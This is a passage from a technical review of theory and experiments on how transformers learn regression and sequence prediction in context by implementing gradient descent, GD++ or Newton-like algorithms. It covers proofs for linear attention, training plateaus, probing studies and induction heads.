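where $\lVert\Gamma\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$ and $d$ the number of inputs, then $uU$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$. With ten inputs of variance 1 and 20 examples per prompt, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.64.

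With the other weights at zero, the gradient vanishes only if $uU=\Gamma^{-1}$ or if the layer predicts zero for every query. The limit on the starting scale $\sigma$ rules out the second outcome because it makes the initial loss lower than the loss of always predicting zero, and gradient flow never raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues leave convergence from other random initializations as an open question.

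The trained layer also has an error that more test examples can't remove. For test prompts with $M$ examples, Zhang and colleagues bound the error by terms of order $1/M$ and $1/N^2$, and only the first shrinks as $M$ grows. In the example with ten inputs, $\Gamma$ is 1.55 times the identity. Even with unlimited test examples, the layer's prediction would be about 65% of the right answer, because training tuned its single step to prompts of 20 examples. Repeated gradient descent steps would remove this error. The layer also fails on inputs with a different covariance, because $\Gamma$ is fixed in its weights.

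### When the task is to predict a sequence

Language models train on every next token, with no separate query. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of training on sequences that follow $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$. Each sequence has its own diagonal matrix $W$, whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed. Each token contains both the current vector and the previous one. The relevant blocks of the single linear layer start as zero or as multiples of the identity.

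Whether gradient descent emerges depends on the first vector. Zheng and colleagues consider products of powers of up to four different coordinates and require the average to be zero whenever one coordinate appears only to the first power. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy this condition. Gradient flow then converges to

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\frac{\eta}{t-1}\sum_{i=2}^{t}x_i\,x_{i-1}^{*}\,x_t ,$$

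where the star marks the conjugate transpose. The sum is one gradient step from $W=0$ on the squared error of predicting each vector from the one before it.

The condition keeps the gradients of the off-diagonal weights at zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that without it, the trained layer generally doesn't perform plain gradient descent. The condition fails when the first vector always consists of ones, because the product of any two coordinates then averages 1. In that case, they recover gradient descent only by restricting the structure of the weights.

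Even when the condition holds, the layer may predict badly. In a long sequence the contributions of other coordinates average out, and the prediction for coordinate $j$, which starts at $x_{1,j}$, is $\eta x_{1,j}^2$ times its true value. No single $\eta$ makes this factor 1 for coordinates that start at different sizes. For a standard normal start, the best $\eta$ in the long-sequence limit is $\mathbb E[x^4]/\mathbb E[x^6]=3/15=0.2$. The prediction is then 0.2 times the true value for a coordinate that starts at 1, and 1.8 times the true value for one that starts at 3. Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer can't recover the sequence from a standard normal start, and they give a stricter condition under which it can. A layer can therefore run gradient descent in its forward pass, which makes it a mesa-optimizer in von Oswald and colleagues' sense, and still fail at its task.

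### Why the loss falls once or in several steps

Most of the proofs merge the key and query matrices, while real transformers train them separately. Merging them changes the path training takes to these solutions but not the end point. *Training dynamics of in-context learning in linear attention* (Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe, 2025) compared the two versions and found markedly different learning trajectories, according to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026).

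Suppose that the covariance is diagonal, with variances $\lambda_j$, and let $\gamma_j$ be the matching entries of $\Gamma$. In the merged version the layer's preconditioner has entries $uU_j$, and gradient flow changes its two factors by

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\sum_j\lambda_j^2U_j(1-\gamma_juU_j),\qquad \frac{dU_j}{dt}=\lambda_j^2\,u\,(1-\gamma_juU_j).$$

When both factors are small, each one slows the other's growth, so the loss stays on a plateau. All directions share the factor $u$, so once the strongest direction has made $u$ large, the others can grow quickly too, and the loss falls in one drop. This agrees with *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), where the merged model has two sets of fixed points and the loss drops as training escapes the set near small initial weights.

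Separate keys and queries remove the shared factor. In the version that *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses, each head has a key vector $k$, a query vector $q$ and a single number $v$ as its value. Its contribution to the preconditioner is $v\,kq^\top$, a matrix of rank one, so one head can learn only one direction. If $v$ and the lengths of $k$ and $q$ all equal $s$, and both vectors point along direction $j$, then

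$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\lambda_j^2s^2(1-\gamma_js^3),$$

and a head that starts at a small size $s_0$ waits for a time of about $1/(\lambda_j^2s_0)$ before it grows.

In one example, two directions have variances 2 and 1, the prompts are very long, and one head is aligned with each direction at a starting scale of $s_0=0.01$. The first head learns its direction at about time 25 and the second at about time 100. The loss falls from 1.5 to 0.5, stays there for most of the run, and then falls to 0. In the merged version, starting at the same scale, both directions are almost fully learned by about time 3.

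Each intermediate plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. With enough heads, there is one fixed point for every subset of the $d$ directions, or $2^d$ in all. On a plateau, the layer already implements a gradient step that uses only the strongest directions, and each drop in the loss adds another direction.

### Solvable training dynamics

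Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, found steps in a model with merged keys and queries. The difference is that their targets are vectors. The output matrix therefore has its own entry for each direction, and no single number links them. If $a_j$ is the product of the two factors for direction $j$, it follows the logistic equation

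$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=2c\,\lambda_j^2\,a_j(1-\gamma_ja_j),$$

where $c$ is the learning rate times the number of training tasks. The solution is an S-shaped curve. From a small starting value $\varepsilon$, it takes a time of about

$$\frac{1}{2c\lambda_j^2}\log\frac{1}{\gamma_j\varepsilon}$$

to approach its limit. A direction with a third of the variance therefore takes roughly nine times as long. The starting value enters only through a logarithm here because two factors grow together, whereas the heads in the previous example had three.

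This exact solution needs strong assumptions. The inputs and all the task matrices must share the same principal directions, the layer's matrices must line up with those directions, and the prompts must be long. Mainali and Teixeira simulated this model and found that the results closely matched the formulas. They also suggest that similar separations of time scale explain sudden improvement in nonlinear transformers, but their theorem doesn't cover those models.

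A finite training set changes the problem again. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, fix the value matrix at the identity and train only the merged key–query matrix. Because no trainable weight now multiplies another, the prediction is linear in the weights and the loss is quadratic. Writing the relevant weights as a vector $\theta$, gradient flow has the solution

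$$\theta(t)=e^{-Ht}\theta(0)+H^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Ht}\big)b ,$$

where the training prompts determine $b$ and, together with any penalty on large weights, $H$. Each eigendirection of $H$ approaches its limit exponentially from the start. There is no saddle at zero to escape, so this model can't produce the plateaus above.

It does show that training on too few tasks leaves some of the layer's weights undetermined. For $D$ inputs the layer has $D(D+1)$ relevant weights, and $P$ prompts can constrain at most $P$ combinations of them. With 100 inputs there are 10,100 relevant weights, so 5,000 training prompts leave at least 5,100 combinations unconstrained. Without a penalty on large weights, these combinations keep their initial values throughout training. Results that assume infinitely many prompts can't show this failure.

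### Softmax attention and classification

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, prove that the loss also plateaus and then drops suddenly with softmax attention. Their model has several heads and learns several regression tasks at once. For suitable initializations, gradient flow begins with a warm-up phase in which the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialize in one task. The loss then falls rapidly as each head settles on a single task, and finally the weights converge. The final error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any such multi-head model can achieve.

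For classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* also proves convergence for one softmax layer. The prompt contains a random unit vector $\theta_0$ and examples with Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$. The layer is trained to output the coefficients that one step of plain gradient descent from $\theta_0$ would produce with learning rate $\alpha$. Training starts from zero and changes only two numbers, one that scales the values and one that scales the attention scores. They converge to within order $1/d$ of $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, respectively, if the number of examples grows at least as fast as $d^2$. With these weights, the layer performs normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss.

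The paper interprets this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one used to supervise them, but a simpler explanation is available. In high dimensions a random $\theta_0$ is almost perpendicular to the true coefficients, and the exponential loss at such a point is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ on nearly every prompt. Dividing by the loss and multiplying by $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ therefore gives almost exactly the plain step with rate $\alpha$. Softmax always normalizes its weights, and the trained scale cancels that normalization on the training data. The difference between the normalized and plain steps becomes important when the same layer runs repeatedly, because the loss then changes from step to step. The paper proves that such a loop approaches the true classifier as the number of loops and examples increases, but it builds the loop by reusing one trained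 layer, without training the loop as a whole.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, treat classification with several classes, where each class has a hidden prototype vector and an input belongs to the class with the closest one. For inputs of length 1, their softmax layer computes the class scores

$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{c_\sigma x_i^\top x_*}}{\sum_i e^{c_\sigma x_i^\top x_*}} ,$$

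where $y_i$ is a vector that marks the class of example $i$. The numerator is a step of kernel gradient descent, and $c_\sigma$ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The denominator lowers the learning rate when many examples lie near the query. Their evidence that training finds these weights is experimental, so kernel gradient descent has no convergence theorem here comparable to the one for linear attention.

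### The distance to full transformers

The largest gap is depth, because the convergence proofs for linear attention cover only one layer. For deeper networks, which could implement other algorithms, the theorems either show that certain weights are critical points of the loss or restrict the weights in advance to ones that implement gradient methods. The proofs also leave out MLPs and assume that each input is already joined to its target, so they don't explain how token binding develops alongside the learning algorithm.

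The proofs also depend on special starting weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett set many weights to zero, and Zheng and colleagues start with multiples of the identity, whereas ordinary training starts with random values. Zheng and colleagues also ran simulations with standard random initialization, which support their theory, but they leave the proof for that case to future work.

There is some reason to think the simplified models are still informative. Ahn and colleagues cite a separate study in which common training algorithms behaved much the same on linear transformers doing regression as on practical transformers trained on language. That similarity concerns how the loss responds to the training method, and it doesn't establish that the larger networks learn the same algorithm. Establishing that requires comparing trained networks directly with known algorithms.

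## Experiments comparing trained regression transformers with known algorithms

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design only on regression prompts. The model had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples of a linear function of 20 variables, with inputs and targets as separate tokens. Inputs and coefficients came from standard Gaussians, the targets had no noise, and every training step used new functions.

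The trained network came close to least squares. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches 0 with 20 examples, because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 coefficients. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. A simpler baseline, which uses the average of the products $y_ix_i$ as the coefficients, did far worse. This baseline is a single gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. Even the best learning rate would leave an error of about 0.34 with 40 examples, by the formula for the optimal linear layer, so the 12 layers must compute much more than one gradient step.

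Memorization can't explain errors this low. Training used 32 million coefficient vectors, but applying the best of them to a new prompt would give an error of around 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 vectors in training, the network still did about as well, although the best of those vectors would give an error of about 0.5.

With fewer than 20 examples, many coefficient vectors fit the prompt perfectly. Least squares conventionally takes the shortest one, which is the projection of the true coefficients onto the directions the examples cover. Garg and colleagues differentiated the network's prediction with respect to the query to find the coefficients it implicitly uses near that query. Over 1,280 prompts, these coefficients pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the projection.

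They also trained separate networks on three kinds of function for which least squares is a poor method:

| Function class | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 (Lasso) |
| Linear, 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (same network trained on the examples) |
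| Decision tree of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (boosted trees) |

The trees depended only on the signs of the inputs. Boosting improved to 0.31 when it received just the signs, but the transformer still did much better. The transformer had the advantage of training on millions of trees of exactly this kind. Even so, the result shows a limit of comparing networks with known algorithms, because the comparison can't identify an algorithm that nobody has written down.

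*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, distinguishes learning an estimator from learning an optimizer. Garg and colleagues' network has clearly learned an estimator, a rule that turns examples into good predictions. To find out whether a network has learned an optimizer, which improves its predictions step by step, researchers have to examine the network's intermediate computations.

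### One trained layer and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues started with a network small enough to inspect, a single layer of linear self-attention with one head. Each prompt had 10 examples, each with 10 input values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each token already contained both an example's inputs and its target. They compared the trained network with the hand-built layer that takes one gradient step from zero. The only fitted number in the hand-built layer was its learning rate, which they set to the value with the lowest loss over 10,000 tasks.

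The experiment measured the distance between the two layers' predictions on 10,000 validation tasks. It also compared the layers' sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query. For a fixed prompt, both layers are linear in the query, so the sensitivities are the coefficients each layer applies to it. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two coefficient vectors point the same way, and a distance of 0 means that they are equal. After training, the losses were identical and the alignment was almost perfect.

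Both layers solve the task poorly. Ten noiseless examples determine the ten coefficients, so least squares would give the exact answer, but the best single gradient step removes only about half of the expected squared error. The trained layer shares this shortcoming, which is stronger evidence that it implements gradient descent than a match between two exact methods would be.

Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. Scaling $W_K^\top W_Q$ up and $PW_V$ down by the same factor leaves the layer's output unchanged, so they first had to put the weights on a common scale. They divided the trained key–query product by the average of its diagonal and multiplied the other product by the same number. The rescaled matrices visibly matched the construction. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones had the same loss as both.

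The trained layer and the layer built to perform gradient descent also behaved alike on inputs larger than those seen in training. When von Oswald and colleagues enlarged the inputs, the loss of both layers rose quickly, because larger inputs make the loss steeper and the learning rate suited only the original range.

They also applied the layer repeatedly, though it had been trained to be applied only once. Both the trained layer and gradient descent diverged. A single step can overshoot along a steep direction and still lower the average loss, but repetition compounds the overshoot. If one step multiplies the error along some direction by −1.2, ten steps make it about six times as large. Reducing each update to 75% of its size changes the factor to −0.65, so the error shrinks. With this damping, both methods lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

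All of these results are expected from the theorems on single layers. The experiment also shows that ordinary training from small random weights reaches the predicted solution.

### Why deeper networks beat plain gradient descent

With two layers, the trained network no longer matched plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a recurrent network that applies one linear layer twice with the same weights. It reached a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate. Its coefficients aligned well with those of gradient descent early in training, but less well as its loss fell further.

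The GD++ variant also multiplies the inputs by $H(X)=I-\gamma XX^\top$ between steps. With fitted values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, it restored the match with the recurrent network, reaching the same loss and aligning with it perfectly.

The fitted $\gamma$ also has an explanation in the data. Von Oswald and colleagues read it from the weights of recurrent networks trained on prompts of different lengths, and measured the range of curvatures (the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$) over 10,000 tasks:

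| Examples per prompt | Smallest and largest curvature | Trained $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0 and 4.6 | 0.179 | 5.6 |
| 25 | 0.10 and 7.7 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 0.67 and 10.8 | 0.056 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 2.9 and 17.2 | 0.029 | 34.5 |

Since $H(X)$ turns a curvature $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, a direction with curvature $1/\gamma$ would vanish from the data, and the next layer could learn nothing about it. In every row, $1/\gamma$ is safely above the largest curvature. With 25 examples, the trained $\gamma$ cuts the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from about 80 to about 16. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.13 would nearly erase the steepest direction.

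GD++ matched a network with five separate layers almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, when $\eta$ and $\gamma$ were fitted separately for each layer (ten numbers in all). A 12-layer network with MLPs and four linear heads per layer also closely resembled GD++.

### Softmax, normalization and MLPs

The match with gradient descent weakens as the network gets closer to a standard transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step with any of the learning rates and starting weights they tried. Two heads came much closer to that loss, and the layer's coefficients then agreed well with gradient descent, though less precisely than those of a linear layer.

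The weights of the two-headed layer suggest why. In theory, subtracting one softmax head from another cancels the unwanted constant that softmax adds to every attention weight. In the trained layer, the off-diagonal entries of the two heads' key–query matrices were nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled each matrix by its head's contribution to the output and added the results, they got a nearly diagonal matrix, as gradient descent requires.

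Layer normalization, which standard transformers use to bring each token's vector to a common mean and scale, also worsened the loss and the alignment. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that averaging over a token's entries destroys information about its input and target. However, the normalized network did better than gradient descent on inputs much larger than those in training.

One experiment tested nonlinear functions by training an MLP followed by linear attention on sine waves with random amplitudes and phases. A control network started from the same MLP weights, but its attention layer was fixed to weights that implement gradient descent. After training, the two networks produced similar curves both before and after the attention layer. This supports the idea that the MLP supplies features and attention fits a linear model to them, at least when the architecture allows little else.

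### Depth and noise change the best match

Akyürek and colleagues compared larger softmax transformers with several textbook methods. Their main network had 16 layers, and they chose its size by searching over depths from 1 to 16 and vector lengths from 16 to 1,024. They measured the average squared difference between two methods' predictions. They also fitted a linear function to a network's predictions on many queries after one prompt, then compared the function's coefficients with those of each textbook method.

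On noiseless problems with eight inputs, the network was closest to least squares on both measures. Ridge regression, nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, and one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time matched it much less closely. This is evidence against the network taking one gradient step but not against it taking many, because gradient descent from zero also eventually reaches the least-squares solution.

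Depending on depth and noise, the networks' predictions were closest to gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares. The widest and deepest networks approached the ideal Bayesian predictor, which is ridge regression when the coefficients and noise are Gaussian. A large enough network therefore seems to learn whichever estimator is best for its training data. A small one can only approximate that estimator, as the single linear layer does.

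Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. In late layers, the probes could recover the coefficient vector and the moments of the data used in regression formulas, such as $X^\top y$. The information was encoded nonlinearly, and a nonlinear probe can do some of the calculation itself. The information a probe recovers also may not affect the network's prediction. Recovering $X^\top y$ would not identify which method the network uses, because it appears in both the least-squares formula and the first gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

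### Newton's method as a rival explanation

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared a network's progress from layer to layer with the progress of known algorithms from step to step. They trained a 12-layer network in the same way as Garg and colleagues, froze it, and trained a new linear readout on the output of each layer, which gave them 12 successive predictions for every prompt. For each prediction, they looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm agreed with it best.

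Their main candidate was iterative Newton, which builds up an approximation $M$ to the inverse of $S=X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k ,\qquad \hat w_k=M_kX^\top y .$$

It is a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Along a direction where $S$ has eigenvalue $s$ and $M_k$ has eigenvalue $m$, the fraction of the coefficient still missing is $1-ms$. Each iteration squares this fraction, whereas gradient descent multiplies it by the same number at every step.

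Suppose that the steepest direction is 100 times as steep as the shallowest and that the learning rate suits the steepest. Each gradient step then leaves 99% of the error along the shallowest direction. If Newton's method also starts with 99% of that error remaining, the two compare as follows:

| Error still to remove | Gradient steps | Newton iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10 | 230 | 8 |
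| 1 part in 1,000 | 688 | 10 |
| 1 part in a million | 1,375 | 11 |
| 1 part in a trillion | 2,750 | 12 |

The step counts are those needed to reach a given final error. For example, 688 gradient steps reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value. In general, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number and $\varepsilon$ is the final error. Newton's method needs about $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

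From the third layer to the ninth, each layer of the transformer advanced by roughly three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer's progress grew exponentially, reaching hundreds for some layers. This growth is expected if the network progresses at a steady rate of Newton iterations per layer, because each iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, and three iterations multiply it by eight.

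Fu and colleagues then tested a harder problem, in which half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the other half. The directions changed randomly between prompts, so no fixed preconditioner could equalize the variances. The transformer's performance matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on ordinary data. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to do as well, or more than 160 per transformer layer.

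The overall similarity scores are weaker evidence than the pace of convergence. The cosine similarity between the transformer's errors and those of Newton's method was 0.991, but gradient descent's score was also high, at 0.957, because both methods end at the least-squares solution. The separate readouts are a possible weakness, because later layers of many networks contain more useful features even when no running estimate passes from layer to layer. In a control experiment by Fu and colleagues, however, the predictions of a 10-layer long short-term memory network didn't improve across its layers, so new readouts alone don't create the effect.

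The paper doesn't claim that the network runs Newton's method specifically. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also kept pace with the layers. The paper proves that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, but a 12-layer network built this way would perform only four iterations, far short of 21. So the trained network must be using either a more efficient construction or a different algorithm.

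In one experiment, networks with 32- or 64-entry vectors could still imitate least squares on 20-dimensional inputs. A symmetric $20\times20$ matrix has 210 distinct entries, so these networks probably didn't store a full inverse at one position, as the Sherman–Morrison construction does. Fu and colleagues' own construction doesn't need to, because it stores the product of $M$ with each input instead.

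Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than it seems, since both groups found that deep networks beat plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature. Plain gradient descent raises the highest power of $S$ in its answer by one per step, while Newton's method roughly doubles it. In GD++, the change to the inputs triples the highest power of the curvature at every layer, so GD++ resembles Newton's method more than its name suggests. Fu and colleagues note later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates iterative Newton by implicitly approximating the inverse, and they count it as support for their view.

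### Identifying an algorithm from its outputs

Even close agreement in predictions doesn't show how a network computes them. For a prompt with the single example $x=(1,2)$, $y=5$, the coefficients $(5,0)$, $(0,2.5)$ and $(1,2)$ all fit. The least-squares formula gives $(1,2)$ because it is the shortest solution. Gradient descent from zero ends there too, because every gradient is a multiple of $(1,2)$, and so does iterative Newton. The three methods would give the same answer to every query, and their sensitivities would have a cosine similarity of 1, even though their intermediate steps differ.

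Another objection to GD++ is that von Oswald and colleagues turned to it after plain gradient descent had failed to match their deeper networks, and they could adjust its extra parameters until it matched well. A family of algorithms with enough free parameters can fit many networks that work in some other way. It also seems suspicious that GD++, if it is the better method, appears with two layers but not with one.

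The weights of a trained recurrent network that applied one layer three times had the pattern GD++ requires. The diagonal entries of $PW_V$ for the inputs were equal in size, and a separate last entry served as the learning rate. Averaging these weights with those of GD++ gave a network that worked as well as either. Single-layer networks don't learn GD++ because reshaping the inputs only helps later layers. With one layer, reshaping them can't affect the prediction, so training doesn't favor it.

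The evidence is weaker for five separate layers. The ten fitted numbers are still few compared with the network's weights, since the two matrix products in each layer together have 242 entries. But the halfway test failed, except with some random starting weights. This doesn't refute GD++, because separate layers can compensate for each other. If one layer halves all the inputs, the next can quadruple its learning rate and give the same prediction, but averaging this network's weights with those of an unchanged network would give worse predictions than either. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected only for scaling within a layer and left better corrections to future work, so for now the identification of GD++ in these networks relies on their outputs. Fu and colleagues' case for a second-order method also relies on outputs, though they used outputs from every layer.

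In more recent work on classification, Dragutinović and colleagues trained single layers to assign points on a sphere to classes. They compared each layer with a gradient step on 512 individual prompts as well as on average, because two methods can have the same average loss but fail on different prompts. For each prediction, they compared the loss, the probability of the correct class and the overall uncertainty. They report that linear layers learned ordinary gradient descent and softmax layers learned the kernel version. They also ran ablations, which remove or replace one component and measure the effect, and concluded that softmax attention does better on harder tasks because of both the shape of its kernel and a learning rate that adapts to the prompt.

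An ablation shows that a component matters for performance. A more specific test of a multilayer network would change an intermediate value and check whether the later layers respond as they would under the proposed algorithm. In the hand-built network for the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the first layer reduces the targets to 1 and 2, and the second raises the prediction at $x=3$ from 3 to 4.5. If an experimenter changed the reduced target at $x=2$ from 2 to 3 between the layers, the second gradient descent step would raise the prediction to 5.1 instead of 4.5. A trained network that performs the same updates should change its prediction by the same amount, whereas one that has already computed its answer in another form might not respond at all.

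## Experiments on transformers trained to predict sequences

Training pushed the regression networks to learn from examples, because every prompt was a set of examples followed by a question. A language model's basic training, by contrast, only teaches it to predict the next token of ordinary text, and in-context learning appears as a by-product. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to this setting by training transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence. They then looked for a learning algorithm inside them.

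The sequences are still artificial. Each one comes from a hidden state $h_t$ that changes by a rule, and the network sees only the observations $s_t$:

$$h_{t+1}=W^*f^*(h_t)+\text{noise},\qquad s_t=C^*h_t+\text{noise}.$$

The matrix $W^*$ is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. In the linear task, $f^*$ and $C^*$ change nothing, so each observation of ten numbers is the previous one rotated or reflected, plus noise. In the partially observed task, $C^*$ reduces a state of 15 numbers to an observation of five. In the nonlinear task, $f^*$ is a small MLP with random weights.

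Every sequence has a new $W^*$, so the network has to estimate it from earlier in the sequence. Training therefore still encourages in-context learning, though the objective never separates examples from questions. In a control experiment where all sequences shared a single $W^*$, one linear layer did far better than a gradient step could, and the signs of inner optimization described below largely disappeared. This fits the 2019 argument that varied tasks favour networks that work out the solution at run time.

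### Turning a sequence into a regression problem

Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the network fits a linear model $\Phi$ to the transitions it has seen so far, by reducing the inner loss

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 .$$

Each pair of adjacent elements serves as an input and its target. For example, in the noiseless sequence $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$, each element is a quarter turn from the last. One gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1 gives $\Phi=\sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top$. After two transitions, this sum equals the quarter-turn matrix. After four, it is twice that matrix, so the prediction for the sixth element is $(0,2)$ instead of $(0,1)$. As in the regression construction, a fixed learning rate suits only one context length, but a sequence model has to predict at every length.

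Least squares avoids the problem by multiplying the current element by the inverse of $SS^\top$, where the columns of $S$ are the past inputs. Here $SS^\top$ is twice the identity, so $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.5,0)$, and the same gradient step then predicts $(0,1)$. Von Oswald and colleagues construct a deep linear transformer on this principle. Most of its layers improve an estimate $\tilde s$ of the preconditioned input, and a single gradient step at the end makes the prediction. Leaving out the ridge penalty, each layer's update is essentially

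$$\tilde s\leftarrow\tilde s+\alpha\,(s_t-SS^\top\tilde s).$$

With $\alpha=0.25$, the first entry goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, converging toward 0.5. The full version also uses the previous estimate, much like momentum, to converge faster. Simply stacking the one-step layers works less well here because the mask stops earlier positions from using later examples. The resulting algorithm is biased and should be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

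The construction needs tokens that contain both the current element and the previous one, but a standard input token contains only one element. If trained networks work this way, their early layers should combine neighbouring tokens and their later layers should perform the optimization.

### Looking for token binding

Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer softmax transformers on standard tokens, then trained linear probes on the output of the first attention layer. At position 50, the probes recovered element 49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for earlier elements. The partially observed task should require a longer memory, because each observation contains five numbers and it takes at least three observations to determine a state of 15 numbers. On that task, the probes recovered elements 46 to 49.

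The attention weights support this interpretation. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, regardless of what the tokens contained. In the nonlinear task, training also made the generator's features easier to decode from the early MLPs. The second stage would need these features, because a linear model can use them to predict the next state.

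### Looking for optimization

To study the later layers, von Oswald and colleagues first used linear attention and tokens that already combined consecutive elements of the sequence. A single trained layer implemented a step of gradient descent almost exactly. Zheng and colleagues later proved this result for a similar model under a condition on the data.

The trained weights of the six-layer transformer had a very regular structure. Each head has two matrix products of 40 by 40 entries, for a total of 3,200 numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the blocks in these matrices with multiples of the identity, which left 16 numbers per head. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the original, and so did a network with weights halfway between the original and compressed ones. This shows that the learned algorithm is simple, but not that it is an optimizer. The 16 numbers come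 from the trained weights, and von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting expression hard to interpret as their proposed algorithm. The data distribution is also the same in all directions, so many good algorithms would probably have weights made of multiples of the identity.

Probes gave more specific evidence. Linear probes recovered both the next element and the preconditioned input $(SS^\top+I/\lambda)^{-1}s_t$, where $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty, more accurately at deeper layers. The first result is weak evidence, since any network that builds up its prediction gradually would produce it. The second is stronger because $S$ differs between sequences, so a linear probe can't calculate the inverse from $s_t$, and a network that only looked up similar past elements would not need it. In the control with a shared $W^*$, the probe for the preconditioned input barely improved with depth.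 However, other ways of solving least squares also use the inverse, and no experiment changed the probed quantity to test whether the prediction changed too.

The same probes succeeded in full transformers with softmax, layer normalization and MLPs. To test whether softmax mattered in these models, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer to reproduce one layer's recorded outputs, then replaced that layer with it. They used inputs of 4 to 60 dimensions. In high dimensions, the replacement barely raised the loss for any layer except the first, which needs softmax to copy a single token. They replaced only one layer at a time, so small errors might still add up if all the later layers were linear.

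The last test compared how loss fell as the context grew. The loss curve of a three-layer transformer nearly matched that of three steps of the proposed algorithm, and a seven-layer transformer matched seven steps. This match is more convincing than the fitted one with GD++ because the algorithm's few parameters were chosen to minimize loss, not to imitate the network. The algorithm also matched on the partially observed tasks when given several past observations joined together, and on the nonlinear tasks when given the output of the generator's MLP. But these curves are averages over many sequences, so they don't show whether individual predictions agree.

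### Induction heads

Researchers had already found token binding in language models, in a circuit called an induction head. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the circuit predicts "B". A first layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's position. A second layer finds the position whose predecessor matches the current token and copies the token there. According to research that von Oswald and colleagues cite, this circuit appears during training at about the same time as in-context learning improves.

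The two theories agree about the first layer and differ about what follows. For vectors, the second layer of an induction head predicts

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}\,\text{softmax}(\beta\,s_{t'}^\top s_t),$$

and a large $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the closest matches. In the quarter-turn sequence, suppose that the current element is $(0,-1)$. The closest of the three earlier elements are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, both at right angles to it. Their successors are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which average to $(0,0)$, while the correct answer is $(1,0)$. Least squares gets this right, because it has learned the rotation and doesn't need to have seen the current element before.

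Close matches become rare in high dimensions. When von Oswald and colleagues increased the dimension and the context length together, retrieval became worse while the error of least squares hardly changed. The trained transformers' later layers also worked without softmax, which retrieval depends on. In text, the same tokens recur exactly, so retrieval may be much more useful to a language model than it is in these experiments.

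### Few-shot regression from a sequence predictor

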